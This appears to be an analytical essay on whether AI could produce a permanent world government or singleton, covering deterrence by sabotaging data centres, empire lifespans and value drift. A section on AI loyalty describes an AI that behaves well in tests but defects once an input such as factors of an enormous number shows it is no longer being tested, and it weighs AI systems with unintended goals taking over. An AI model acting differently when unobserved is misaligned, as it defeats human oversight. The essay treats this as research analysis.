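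A country that stole the leader's model weights would close only part of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues expect power to depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them. With a tenth of the leader's chips, the country could run only about a tenth as many copies, which would be a serious disadvantage if those copies were doing the research.

Rivals who can't catch up might try to hold the leader back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw a rival approaching a strategic monopoly could begin with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt the rival's training data or chips, openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of its data centres, and as a last resort bomb them. Knowing this, no state would try to gain such a monopoly.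 Burying the data centres would offer little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers already deter each other in this way.

For MAIM to prevent unification, rivals have to notice a superintelligence project in time to stop it. "Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity" argues that a state could hide a superintelligence, especially with help from earlier AI systems. Foreign governments did not inspect the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme until two years after a defector revealed it. In an accelerating AI race, a delay of a few months might be enough for the project to succeed.

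Sabotage also slows only some kinds of progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one data centre. As these improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites, a project will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced AI without a large data centre that anyone could bomb. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI but probably not stop it for good. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the likely result as a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

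Postponement doesn't necessarily make unification less likely. A standoff replaces the one-time risk of each technological advance with a risk that builds up for as long as the standoff lasts. If deterrence has a 2% chance of failing each year, it has a 64% chance of failing within fifty years. The delay lowers the total risk only if the powers use it to reach a more stable arrangement, such as a treaty that AI systems enforce.

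A standoff also gives the side that is falling behind a reason to attack early. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to impose a world government. This is weak evidence against the idea that anyone with a decisive advantage will use it, because the early American arsenal was small and probably could not have subdued the Soviet Union.

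AI will also help defenders, and the effect on unification depends on what they defend. If AI makes territory, submarines and power grids safer, the leader will find it harder to conquer anyone. If it makes computer networks safer, it may protect the leader from theft and sabotage, which are two of the best ways for rivals to keep up. Nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the balance between attack and defence matters especially between great powers, because their resources are fairly similar.

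### How large the leads have been

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Epoch's figures run to June 2026.

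These numbers count models rather than companies, so one company could pull ahead even if the top model kept changing. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the highest score from the company's own GPT-5.4 Pro.

The lead in AI has been much more stable among countries than among companies. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch's scores for 2026 fit this pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. Since states are much more likely than companies to conquer the world, the steady American lead matters more for unification than the rapid turnover among American models.

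Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind either. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag at three months. As long as companies keep releasing such models, a country with enough chips can stay within half a year of the frontier without stealing anything. But a government that came to see AI as a decisive weapon would probably stop companies from releasing them.

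The index measures how well a model answers questions and carries out tasks, so none of these leads is a lead in power. It doesn't measure how many copies of the model its owner can run, whether the country's army uses it, or how many drones and missiles the country can build. It also leaves out systems that developers keep to themselves, which would matter most in a secret bid for dominance. A country could be first on the index and still be unable to defeat a nuclear-armed rival two years behind.

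A lead that matters little now could also come to matter much more. If AI made research ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would be worth nearly six years of progress at the present pace. The recent figures show that no country has a large lead yet, but MacAskill's argument depends on how much a lead of a few months will matter during the transition, which the figures can't show.

### An explicit forecast

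"Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity" gives a two-thirds chance that the leading AI project will try to make one nation dominant and a one-third chance that it will aim for a multipolar outcome. The post gives an attempt at dominance only a one-quarter chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, on the grounds that the leader will cut corners on safety, and gives a multipolar attempt a three-quarters chance. Together, these estimates imply about a 17% chance of a unipolar outcome, 25% of a multipolar one and 58% of catastrophe. The post puts the chance that the outcome will be settled by the end of 2031 at around 50%.

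These are one person's estimates, and the results are sensitive to them. If half of all attempts at dominance avoided catastrophe, the unipolar share would double to 33%. The calculation also assumes that every attempt that avoids catastrophe succeeds, but in one of the post's stories, the other nuclear powers catch a nation secretly trying to dominate them and force it to share control.

The forecast does little to support the claim that a multipolar world could last. In it, an outcome counts as multipolar if no nation has a decisive strategic advantage up to the end of this century. The rest of this century is shorter than one of the periods in the accumulation argument.

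The forecast is compatible with a probability of a singleton anywhere from about 17% to almost 100%, depending on how the cases in its multipolar and catastrophe categories turn out. The multipolar category includes the jointly run superintelligence and a treaty under which AI systems prevent any nation from ever taking over a large part of the others. Either could be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. The catastrophe category includes worlds in which AI has destroyed or disempowered humanity, whether one system rules afterwards or several compete.

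## Whether a singleton could prevent its own end

Premise 2 requires that a singleton never end, however it comes about. The premise can look trivial or far-fetched, depending on how one reads the definition of a singleton.

### Permanence by definition

A singleton in Bostrom's sense can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. If we take this strictly, premise 2 is almost true by definition, because a world government that rebels could overthrow was never a singleton. But premise 1 must then be about the chance of forming a singleton in this strict sense. Suppose that a world government has a 1% chance of forming in each century, and that only one world government in ten could defeat every later threat. The hazard rate for a strict singleton is then about 0.1% per century, and the average wait is about 1,000 centuries instead of 100. The history of conquest and federation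 helps a little in estimating how likely a world government is to form, but it is almost no help in estimating how likely one is to defeat every later threat, because no world government has ever existed.

A looser reading counts any single agency at the top level as a singleton. This makes premise 1 easier to satisfy, but somebody still has to show that such an agency would last. Anyone who uses the loose reading for premise 1 and the strict one for premise 2 is using "singleton" in two different senses.

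Even a strict singleton could end. If it had the power to suppress every secession, it might still decide to permit one. It could also face what Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) calls universal inevitable threats, which no agency could stop. Candidates include heat death; a Big Rip, in which the expansion of space tears everything into elementary particles; and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space spreads at the speed of light and destroys whatever it reaches. These would also destroy any potential rivals and so could not bring back a multipolar world, which makes them less dangerous to premise 2 than threats that leave survivors.

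### How governments have ended

In their report for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that an institution could last for millions of years. They start by explaining why past governments did not last.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. A world government would face no foreign states. Governments also change course when leaders die and successors with different views replace them, but medicine might abolish ageing, and AI systems do not age.

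New technology can change what people value. Agriculture favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop at technological maturity. Even before then, an invention would have to help some powerless group enough to defeat a coalition that already controlled nearly everything.

Many rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. If a regime replaced its soldiers and police with loyal AI systems, rebels would have to defeat all its forces by themselves.

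It is unclear how much each cause matters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. But the economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right. Most dictators lose power long before old age, so abolishing ageing would add little to the average reign, but the deaths of the few who die in office, like Stalin and Mao, may matter most.

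The hazards from separate causes add up, so a regime has to deal with all of them to prevent its own end. If it faces four equal dangers and removes three, it lasts four times as long on average but still ends eventually.

### Storing a goal without errors

To pursue the same goal for a million years, an institution needs a lasting record of that goal. A written constitution is a poor record, because its drafters can't foresee every question. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a whole mind instead, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Later generations could ask it what the founders would have wanted.

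Computers can keep such a record intact by storing several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others, and a computer compares and repairs the copies once a year. With three copies, the majority has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each year, so the bit will probably go wrong within 10,000 years. With 21 copies, the chance of an error over a billion years is about 3 in 100 million. Protecting a store of a million billion bits equally well takes only 43 copies of each bit.

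The calculation fails if one event can damage many copies at once, as when a meteorite hits the building that holds them. Scattering the copies across the Earth, and later across space, leaves only worldwide catastrophes and deliberate attacks as threats of this kind. In Eubanks's hard drive example, the same kind of shared danger eventually destroys the data, however many drives the owner adds.

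### Keeping AI systems loyal to it

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. But an AI could run perfectly and still change its goals, because it has to keep learning about the world. The concepts that define its goals may also shift. For example, an AI that has to preserve democracy might need to decide whether a digital mind that copies itself a thousand times gets a thousand votes.

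Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose giving as little power as possible to systems that have been learning for a long time. When a hard question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI and tells it only the facts it needs. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The institution can also start several copies and present the facts to each in a different order. If their answers depend on the order, something other than the original goal is determining them. Systems that do routine work are frequently reset to a tested state, and those that need long experience work under less experienced supervisors.

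Taking a majority vote among copies removes drift that is random. It doesn't help if the same persuasive argument would change every copy's mind.

Tests can miss disloyalty as well. An AI might behave well until it sees something its testers could not have produced, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has managed to factorise. The AI could easily check the factors and take them as a sign that it was no longer in a test. The institution could supervise the AI whenever such an input appeared, or inspect its internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

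An institution that was still worried could forbid troublesome arguments, even if this halted philosophy. It could go further and stop all technological change, but Finnveden and his co-authors point out that if it did so too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Permanence might therefore require sacrifices that few founders would accept.

All this assumes that people learn how to make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would need only an easier version of that skill, because human-level systems would be enough and, without competitors, it could use very slow and expensive methods to check them. If people never learn even this, Finnveden and his co-authors expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up ruling the world, which might or might not produce a singleton.

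### Holding down rivals

The institution also has to stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to challenge it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme method, in which one loyal AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, it cost $10 an hour to rent eight processors that together could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's present output. A hundredfold fall in price would cut this to about 6% of output. The price of computation has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade, so the method could become affordable within a few decades, or sooner if AI speeds up technological progress.

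They think much less would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, gathering comparable power, or leaving for regions of space it did not control. Their main doubt is about computer security, because in a centralised world a single hack might do worldwide damage that it couldn't do in a divided one.

Natural disasters are a smaller threat, though not a negligible one over such periods. Ord estimates the natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If a singleton faced that risk in every century, it would have a 63% chance of ending within a million years. A singleton run by machines should face a lower risk. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled.

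### How confident the case is

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about storing goals and suppressing rivals solid. They are less sure about loyalty and drift, because they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years, since it could stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and say the idea deserves a probability of at least 20%.

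They allow three main exceptions. An alien civilisation might already be stronger than ours at first contact, though the best models they know of suggest that we will not see one for billions of years. Usable resources will eventually run out. And we may still discover surprising physics, since people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few centuries. Only aliens could turn a singleton back into one power among several. That danger would pass after about 150 billion years, when the expansion of space should have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach.

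These estimates concern what somebody could build, but Premise 2 is about whatever singleton actually forms, including one whose founders lack the technology or don't want to rule forever. So even certainty that a permanent institution is feasible would not prove the premise. Finnveden and his co-authors address part of this difficulty by pointing out that an institution need not be stable from the beginning. It could start with a few decades of security and use that time to make itself secure for longer.

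### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill imagines a new world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they can rule for another twenty, then use the twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it could turn a short period of power into indefinite rule.

How long such a regime lasts depends on what "very likely" means. Suppose that the first term is ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and every term has a 5% chance of ending in failure. About a quarter of these regimes (0.95^27) survive the first 27 terms, which add up to about 1.3 billion years. But about half fail within 160,000 years, and none lasts forever, because the chance of surviving n terms shrinks towards zero as n grows.

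The yearly risk does keep falling, since each 5% is spread over twice as many years as the last. It falls roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the regime's age, like the 0.1/t path for unification, and so too slowly to keep the total finite. For a regime to have any chance of lasting forever, the chance of failure per term has to shrink as well, and fast enough:

| Chance of failure in each term | Lasts a million years | Lasts a billion years | Lasts forever |
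|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| 5%, then 5%/2, 5%/3, 5%/4 and so on | 84% | 82% | 0% |
| 5%, falling by a tenth each term | 65% | 62% | 60% |
| 5%, halving each term | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The second regime is more likely than the third to last a billion years, although only the third has a chance of lasting forever. If the future is finite, the difference between a permanent regime and a very durable one hardly matters. But a 25% chance is far from near-certainty. To have a 95% chance of lasting a billion years, a regime whose terms double in length would need a failure chance of about 0.2% per term.

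The chance of failure may shrink over time, because leaders could learn from experience and new technology would stop disrupting their plans once there was none left to invent. Some of the 5% may also reflect doubt about whether the regime's basic design is sound. Regimes with unsound designs would tend to fail early, and the rest would not face that risk again each term.

But each term is longer than any the regime has survived before. In the thirteenth term, the leaders would be planning for about 41,000 years. A safeguard that had already worked for that long could still have a flaw that takes 60,000 years to appear.

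MacAskill's leaders want to stay in power from the start. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), argues that even a society that doesn't want permanence keeps getting chances to adopt that goal, and that a government that does want it could lock itself in within a few years. This repeats the accumulation argument and shares its weakness, since something else may happen first. If a temporary world government has a 2% chance per century of making itself permanent and a 1% chance of breaking up, its chance of ever becoming permanent is only two in three. Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his case.

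### Drifting values

Tomasik doubts that a civilisation could keep its goals fixed. Future AI may resemble an economy more than a single mind, with many systems pursuing their own aims and no central statement of a shared goal. A world government made up of such systems would change its values as its membership changed. AI might also make values drift faster, because digital minds are much easier to edit than human brains, which evolve slowly and resemble one another.

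Self-improvement makes the difficulty worse. Before adopting a smarter successor, an AI would have to check that the successor shared its goals, which is hard for a less intelligent system to do. Tomasik suspects that systems capable of open-ended learning may also be the hardest to prove anything about.

A singleton can last while its values change. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, through collective farming, the Cultural Revolution and the growth of a large private economy. People who care which values govern the future have good reason to worry about such drift, but premise 2 requires only that a single agency stay in control. Changing values threaten that control if the singleton's parts develop different values, or if the singleton comes to value its own dissolution.

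The first danger is greatest in space. A government spread across many star systems would wait years for an answer to every message, and its colonies might diverge in the meantime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that colonies could carry identical copies of the original goals and a fixed procedure for settling any differences when they met. This might work, but only if every expedition were as free of drift as the home government.

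A singleton could also stop improving its AI, because no competitor would overtake it. This is a good reply to the worry about self-improvement, and it partly answers Hanson too. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that people who worry about value drift want long-term stability "in a universe that more naturally changes". He thinks that even AI systems that kept their values in a small, protected part of their code would face competition and shifts in who has influence. But he grants that a world government might be able to prevent both, so his objection is much stronger against rival powers that want to preserve their values than against a singleton.

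### Decay from within

Hanson has a different worry, that a world government might itself decay with age. Individual organisms, firms, empires, legal systems and large pieces of software tend to decay this way, whereas biospheres and open industries keep renewing themselves through competition. His Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?* asks which group global governance belongs to. A singleton looks more like the first group, since it has no competitors at the highest level.

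In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that weak government may have been a big reason for the competition that kept past cultures adaptive. Stronger government might let a culture do without that competition and drift further into dysfunction, in which case better administration would not be a cure. *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, adds the danger that a world government could pursue bad goals very effectively.

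But decay doesn't always bring an institution down. A badly run firm usually closes because customers go elsewhere, and a weak state may lose its territory to a neighbour. A singleton has no such competitors, so it could stay in poor condition for a very long time. Decay would end it only by weakening its control over its territory or its police. That seems quite possible with human officials and less likely with machines that return to a tested state every week, though the resetting software may itself become too complicated for anyone to maintain.

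Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep different societies going within its borders. They could compete and learn from one another, which should help prevent decay. But each would have its own leaders and way of life, and the singleton would have to make sure none became strong enough to leave.

### Stable totalitarianism

A totalitarian regime demands its population's complete submission to the state. Most such regimes have lasted only a few decades. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) examines whether a future one could last far longer. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether the short lives of past regimes were inherent or accidental.

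Caplan thinks the main problem for totalitarian regimes is succession. The next leaders have to believe in the system, but they can see that people in freer countries live better. If the regime cuts them off from the outside world, it falls dangerously far behind its rivals. A world government would avoid this dilemma because it would have no rivals and there would be no freer countries. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and any technology that helps to solve the succession problem the main technological danger.

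AI might solve this problem. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who lives on as a computer program and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy would want good things for itself, and the copies could end up in conflict. For this reason, among others, Finnveden and his co-authors expect purpose-built AI systems to serve a lasting institution better than copies of a human brain.

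An evolutionary psychologist raises another objection in *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. As long as the regime's subjects reproduce, natural selection will favour any trait that helps them resist or exploit it. A regime with fixed values would be brittle, and its subjects would eventually find a way round it, but one that adapted would no longer be the same regime.

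The second half of this dilemma is weak, because a regime can change its methods while keeping its aims, as a chess program can learn new openings and still play to win. The first half assumes that the regime leaves its subjects' evolution alone. A commenter in the same forum discussion notes that it might control reproduction or alter people's genes to make them docile. MacAskill thinks the rulers may design a population that supports them, in which case they would hardly need surveillance. The commenter also compares society to the body, which has kept its cells under control for hundreds of millions of years. But about one person in five develops cancer, even though each body has to keep control for only a few decades.

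In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability to a totalitarian world government that emerges within the next thousand years and lasts for at least another thousand. An older version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism, but Caplan's estimate only requires the government to last a thousand years. A newer version puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. It includes a 5% chance that a dictator who tried to entrench himself permanently would succeed if the technology allowed it.

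None of these figures is an estimate of how long a singleton would last once it existed. Caplan's 5% combines the chance that a totalitarian world government forms with the chance that it endures. 80,000 Hours puts its figure as low as 5% partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, and a dictator who already ruled everyone would not face that resistance. The figures also leave out non-totalitarian singletons.

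### Giving up power by choice

A singleton that nobody could overthrow might still end because its rulers wanted it to. Emperor Charles V abdicated in 1555–56 and divided his lands between his son and his brother. In 1991 the Soviet government had an army of several million and the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but largely declined to use force to keep its republics together. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might one day give up power. But he thinks a dictator may well want to entrench that power indefinitely, and would be less likely to reflect at length on his values because he would never have to hear an opposing argument.

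Even a small chance that a singleton will choose to dissolve itself matters if that chance persists. If the chance is one in a thousand per century, the singleton will almost certainly dissolve itself within a million years.

Rulers could guard in advance against changing their minds. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own preferences precisely, so a ruler could give himself an unshakeable wish to stay in power and a wish never to change that wish. An AI that enforced a constitution could be protected from changing its goals in a similar way. But people would have to choose this, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution they could not change later.

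They think a more attractive arrangement might resist all changes except a few kinds that its founders endorse, such as changes made by vote. Citizens of a democratic singleton could then still vote to dissolve it unless its constitution ruled that out. If they feared a return of war, they might well rule it out. Germany's constitution puts a few of its principles, including its federal structure, beyond amendment, though it could not stop Germans from adopting a new constitution.

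## What follows if a singleton can break up

If a fixed chance of unification in every century makes unification nearly certain in the long run, a fixed chance of break-up makes the end of any singleton nearly certain too. Without premise 2, the argument from accumulated chances therefore implies that the world will alternate between one power and many.

"Singleton" has to have its looser meaning here, any single agency at the top level.

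### The two-state model

Suppose a divided world has a chance p of unifying in each century, and a singleton has a chance q of breaking up. Let x be the probability that a singleton exists in a given century. One will exist in the next century if the present one survives or if a divided world unifies, so the new probability is

x × (1 − q) + (1 − x) × p

Whatever its starting value, this probability moves towards a level at which it stops changing. At that level unifications and break-ups balance, so (1 − x) × p equals x × q, which gives

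x = p / (p + q)

The average lengths of the two kinds of period give the same result. Divided periods last 1/p centuries on average and singletons last 1/q, so a singleton exists for 1/q out of every 1/p + 1/q centuries. This derivation doesn't require constant rates. If the periods are independent of one another, the share depends only on their average lengths.

If p is 1% and q is 4%, the world stays divided for 100 centuries at a time on average and each singleton lasts 25, so singletons rule 20% of the time. If q is only 0.01%, they rule 99% of the time. The table keeps p at 1%:

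| Chance of break-up per century | Average life of a singleton | Share of time under a singleton | New singletons per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,500 years | 20% | about 80 |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 50% | about 50 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 91% | about 9 |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 99% | about 1 |

The claim that a singleton will exist at some time is very different from the claim that, from some time on, a singleton will always exist. In an endless future, the first has a probability of one and the second a probability of zero in every row of the table. With a 4% chance of break-up, a singleton would form about 80 times in a million years, yet there would be a four in five chance that the world was divided at a random date.

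The second claim can be true only if the hazard of break-up falls fast enough that its total over all future time is finite. This happens, for example, if a regime's chance of failure halves with each term.

### Small shocks and the fall of hegemonies

The two-state model takes p and q as given. In *Dynamics in stochastic evolutionary models*, the economists Levine and Modica (2016) offer one account of where such rates come from. They study systems in which strong forces hold a situation in place and small random shocks occasionally disturb it. The resistance of a change is the number of unlikely steps it requires. If each unlikely step has probability ε and leaving a situation takes R of them, the average wait is roughly (1/ε)^R periods. With ε at 1%, a resistance of 2 means a wait of about 10,000 periods, and a resistance of 3 means about a million.

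Their introductory example is a game unrelated to states. Five players each choose between two actions, G and B. When two players meet, each gets 2 if both chose G, 1 if both chose B, and nothing if their choices differ. In each period, one randomly selected player may reconsider. The player nearly always picks the action that gives the highest payoff against the other four, but with a small probability ε picks at random.

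When everybody plays B, nobody gains by switching alone, and one accidental switch to G doesn't change that. After two accidents, a player still on B faces two G players and two B players. G now yields an average of 1 and B only 0.5, so the whole group can move to G without further accidents. Leaving "all G" takes three accidents, because with only two players on B, the others still do best with G.

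Given the transition probabilities, if ε is 1%, the group takes about 17,000 periods on average to move from "all B" to "all G", and about 3.4 million to move back. It therefore spends about 199 times as long in "all G". If ε is 0.1%, the ratio is about 2,000. Both conventions eventually break down, but the group spends nearly all its time in the one that is harder to leave, and that share grows as the shocks become rarer.

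Levine and Modica then apply the method to societies that compete for land, of which at most one unit changes hands per period. They use "hegemony" for a society that holds all the land, so their hegemony is more like a singleton that can fall than a leading power among rivals. Each society's state power varies with recessions, epidemics, reforms and other internal changes. A stable hegemony with enough power loses land only through unlikely shocks. When it does lose some, the land can pass to a new society, such as a revolutionary movement trying out new institutions, so a challenger can arise without any foreign territory to start from.

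In the model, the most dangerous challengers are zealots, who disregard their own interests and can therefore generate more power than any stable society. They take one unit after another, and the old hegemony can no longer resist once they hold half the land, if not sooner. But fanatical devotion doesn't last, so the zealots soon lose the land, and any stable society may form the next hegemony. More powerful hegemonies take more shocks to bring down. If one hegemony falls after five shocks and another after three, and each shock has a 10% chance, the first lasts roughly 100 times as long. The world therefore spends most of its time under the most powerful hegemonies, although they all eventually fall.

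In terms of the two-state model, p is large and q is tiny. But p is large because Levine and Modica's model assumes that the weakest society that still holds land can always lose another unit without any unlikely shock, so a divided world moves towards hegemony by itself. This assumption excludes the possibility that nuclear weapons could protect a small state or that an alliance could protect the weak.

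If division can also resist change, the result may reverse. Suppose that ending a balance of power takes two shocks, such as a working missile shield and the collapse of the main alliance, while ending a world state takes only one, such as a disputed succession. With a 1% chance of each shock, the balance lasts roughly 100 times as long as the world state, and the world is divided about 99% of the time. In the model, lasting hegemony also fails to form if even the most powerful stable society is too weak to hold all the land.

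### The Qing and the perfect storm

Levine and Modica's model predicts many failed rebellions before a hegemony falls, especially when the state is at its weakest. The successful rebellion should be quick, because every setback would require another unlikely shock. A long period of warring states should follow, in which land passes back and forth, and then the next hegemony should rise rapidly. If the land consists of many small units, the fall and the rise take time roughly proportional to the number of units, but the period of warring states takes time proportional to the square of that number.

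They compare this with the end of China's last dynasty, the Qing. From the early nineteenth century China suffered a long economic depression, the opium trade and repeated foreign intervention. Between 1839 and 1910 the dynasty lost its outlying territories of Korea, Indochina and Taiwan but defeated every attempt to overthrow it, including a 15-year revolt. In 1911 a series of revolts overthrew it in less than a year. Warlords, Nationalists, Communists and Japanese invaders then fought over the country for about 35 years. By 1946 the Communists held about a quarter of the territory and a third of the population, and by 1949 they had driven the Nationalists to Taiwan.

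The case fits the model well, but Levine and Modica present it only as an illustration, and one well-chosen example cannot test a model. Foreign powers also did much to weaken the Qing, and a world state would face no foreign powers.

Their general point that well-designed systems fall only when several things go wrong together is more useful for judging premise 2. One example is an airliner that crashed near Zurich in 2001 after seven separate mishaps, none very unlikely. They also argue that the Roman Empire had survived plague, recession, corruption and migration many times, often in combination, before all four struck at once.

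Suppose a singleton falls only if several independent safeguards fail in the same year, each with a 1% chance of failing. With three safeguards it lasts a million years on average, and with five it lasts ten billion, which is longer than the Earth will stay habitable. Such a singleton is an absorbing state for practical purposes, even though it can still break up. But as with Eubanks's hard drives, the calculation fails if a single event could disable all the safeguards.

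### How long states have lasted

The lifetimes of past empires provide some evidence about q. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that they follow an exponential distribution, as they would if every empire faced the same risk of collapse at every age. His 41 empires lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*.

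Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with 168 empires and got a similar result. They lasted 298 years on average, and the longest-lived, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, survived for around 2,000 years. The median was 210 years, close to the median of about 207 for an exponential distribution with the same average. Ciliberti cautions that the data give no good reason to reject an exponential distribution but do not prove that it is the right one.

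A larger study found a different pattern. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis, which doctors use to study the risk of death, to hundreds of premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries, then stayed about level. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), this held in two separate databases of 324 and 291 states. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and exploitative institutions could make a state less resilient over time.

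Unlike a person's risk of dying, a state's risk of collapse eventually stops rising. The human risk doubles about every six to seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

States may keep ageing after two centuries, even though their measured risk of collapse stays level. If some states are sturdier than others, the fragile ones tend to collapse first, which leaves mostly sturdy ones among the older states. That alone should make the measured risk fall with age, so if it stays level, each state's own risk may be rising. The same reasoning applies to the constant risk that Arbesman and Ciliberti found.

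None of the three studies found that the risk falls as states get older. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" requires the risk to fall fast enough for the total to stay small. The studies are weak evidence against his scenario, because the rulers of old empires lacked the tools he has in mind.

If singletons lasted 298 years on average and a divided world had a 1% chance of unifying per century, a singleton would exist only about 3% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because the data behind the 298-year average don't only count break-ups. They count a state as ended after anything from a change of ruling elite to full collapse. Researchers building the larger database planned to label each ending as a collapse, transformation, conquest or dynastic shift, according to *Key concepts*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. For example, the Qing replaced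 the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century, but after some decades of war China was again a single empire.

Estimates of how long empires last depend heavily on what counts as one empire. Ciliberti counts each Chinese dynasty separately, which gives lifetimes of a few centuries, whereas Levine and Modica treat China's imperial institutions as lasting from about 605 to 1911, or about 1,300 years. The longer figure includes times when several states divided China between them, as in the early tenth century. Neither method gives the average length of an unbroken period of unity, which is the quantity that matters for premise 2.

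The world has also become less fragmented over time, even though individual empires have collapsed. Taagepera, in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, calculates that the effective number of separate political units, measured by area, fell from close to a million to 24 over 5,000 years. Extrapolating his trend gives a single world polity around the year 4000. This suggests that p has been rising, whereas the two-state model assumes constant rates.

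### An empire without neighbours

Nearly all the states in these data had outside rivals, and a world state would have none. Ciliberti thinks such rivalry explains why age did not protect empires. An empire's neighbours compete for the same resources and keep adapting, so it never gains a lasting advantage. A world state would not face this risk. The data also exclude modern states. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) explains that Scheffer's team left them out partly because many still exist and partly because they now behave in fundamentally different ways.

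One estimate of how much safer a world state would be comes from a computer model in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, which simulates agrarian states in the Old World. There, about 30% of states collapse from within and their neighbours annex the rest. If the same split applied to Ciliberti's empires and the risks were constant, removing foreign conquest would extend their average life from 298 years to about 1,000. With p at 1%, singletons would then rule about 9% of the time.

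Even this may overestimate how long a singleton would last. The largest empires in the model have few rivals able to invade them, yet they don't last correspondingly longer, because all of them collapse from within. As the population grows, more people compete for a limited number of elite positions, and eventually the state breaks down. The modeller built this mechanism into every agrarian state, so the result doesn't show that a modern world state would share it. It does show that removing foreign enemies need not make a state last much longer if internal causes of collapse grow with its size or age.

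The archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told Washington State University that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. A world state would not face invasion, but it could still face these other triggers.

Immanuel Kant reached a similar conclusion by argument. In his 1795 essay "Perpetual Peace", he preferred separate states to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He thought laws lose their force as the territory they govern grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally decay into anarchy. His argument is a reason to expect q to be high even without rivals.

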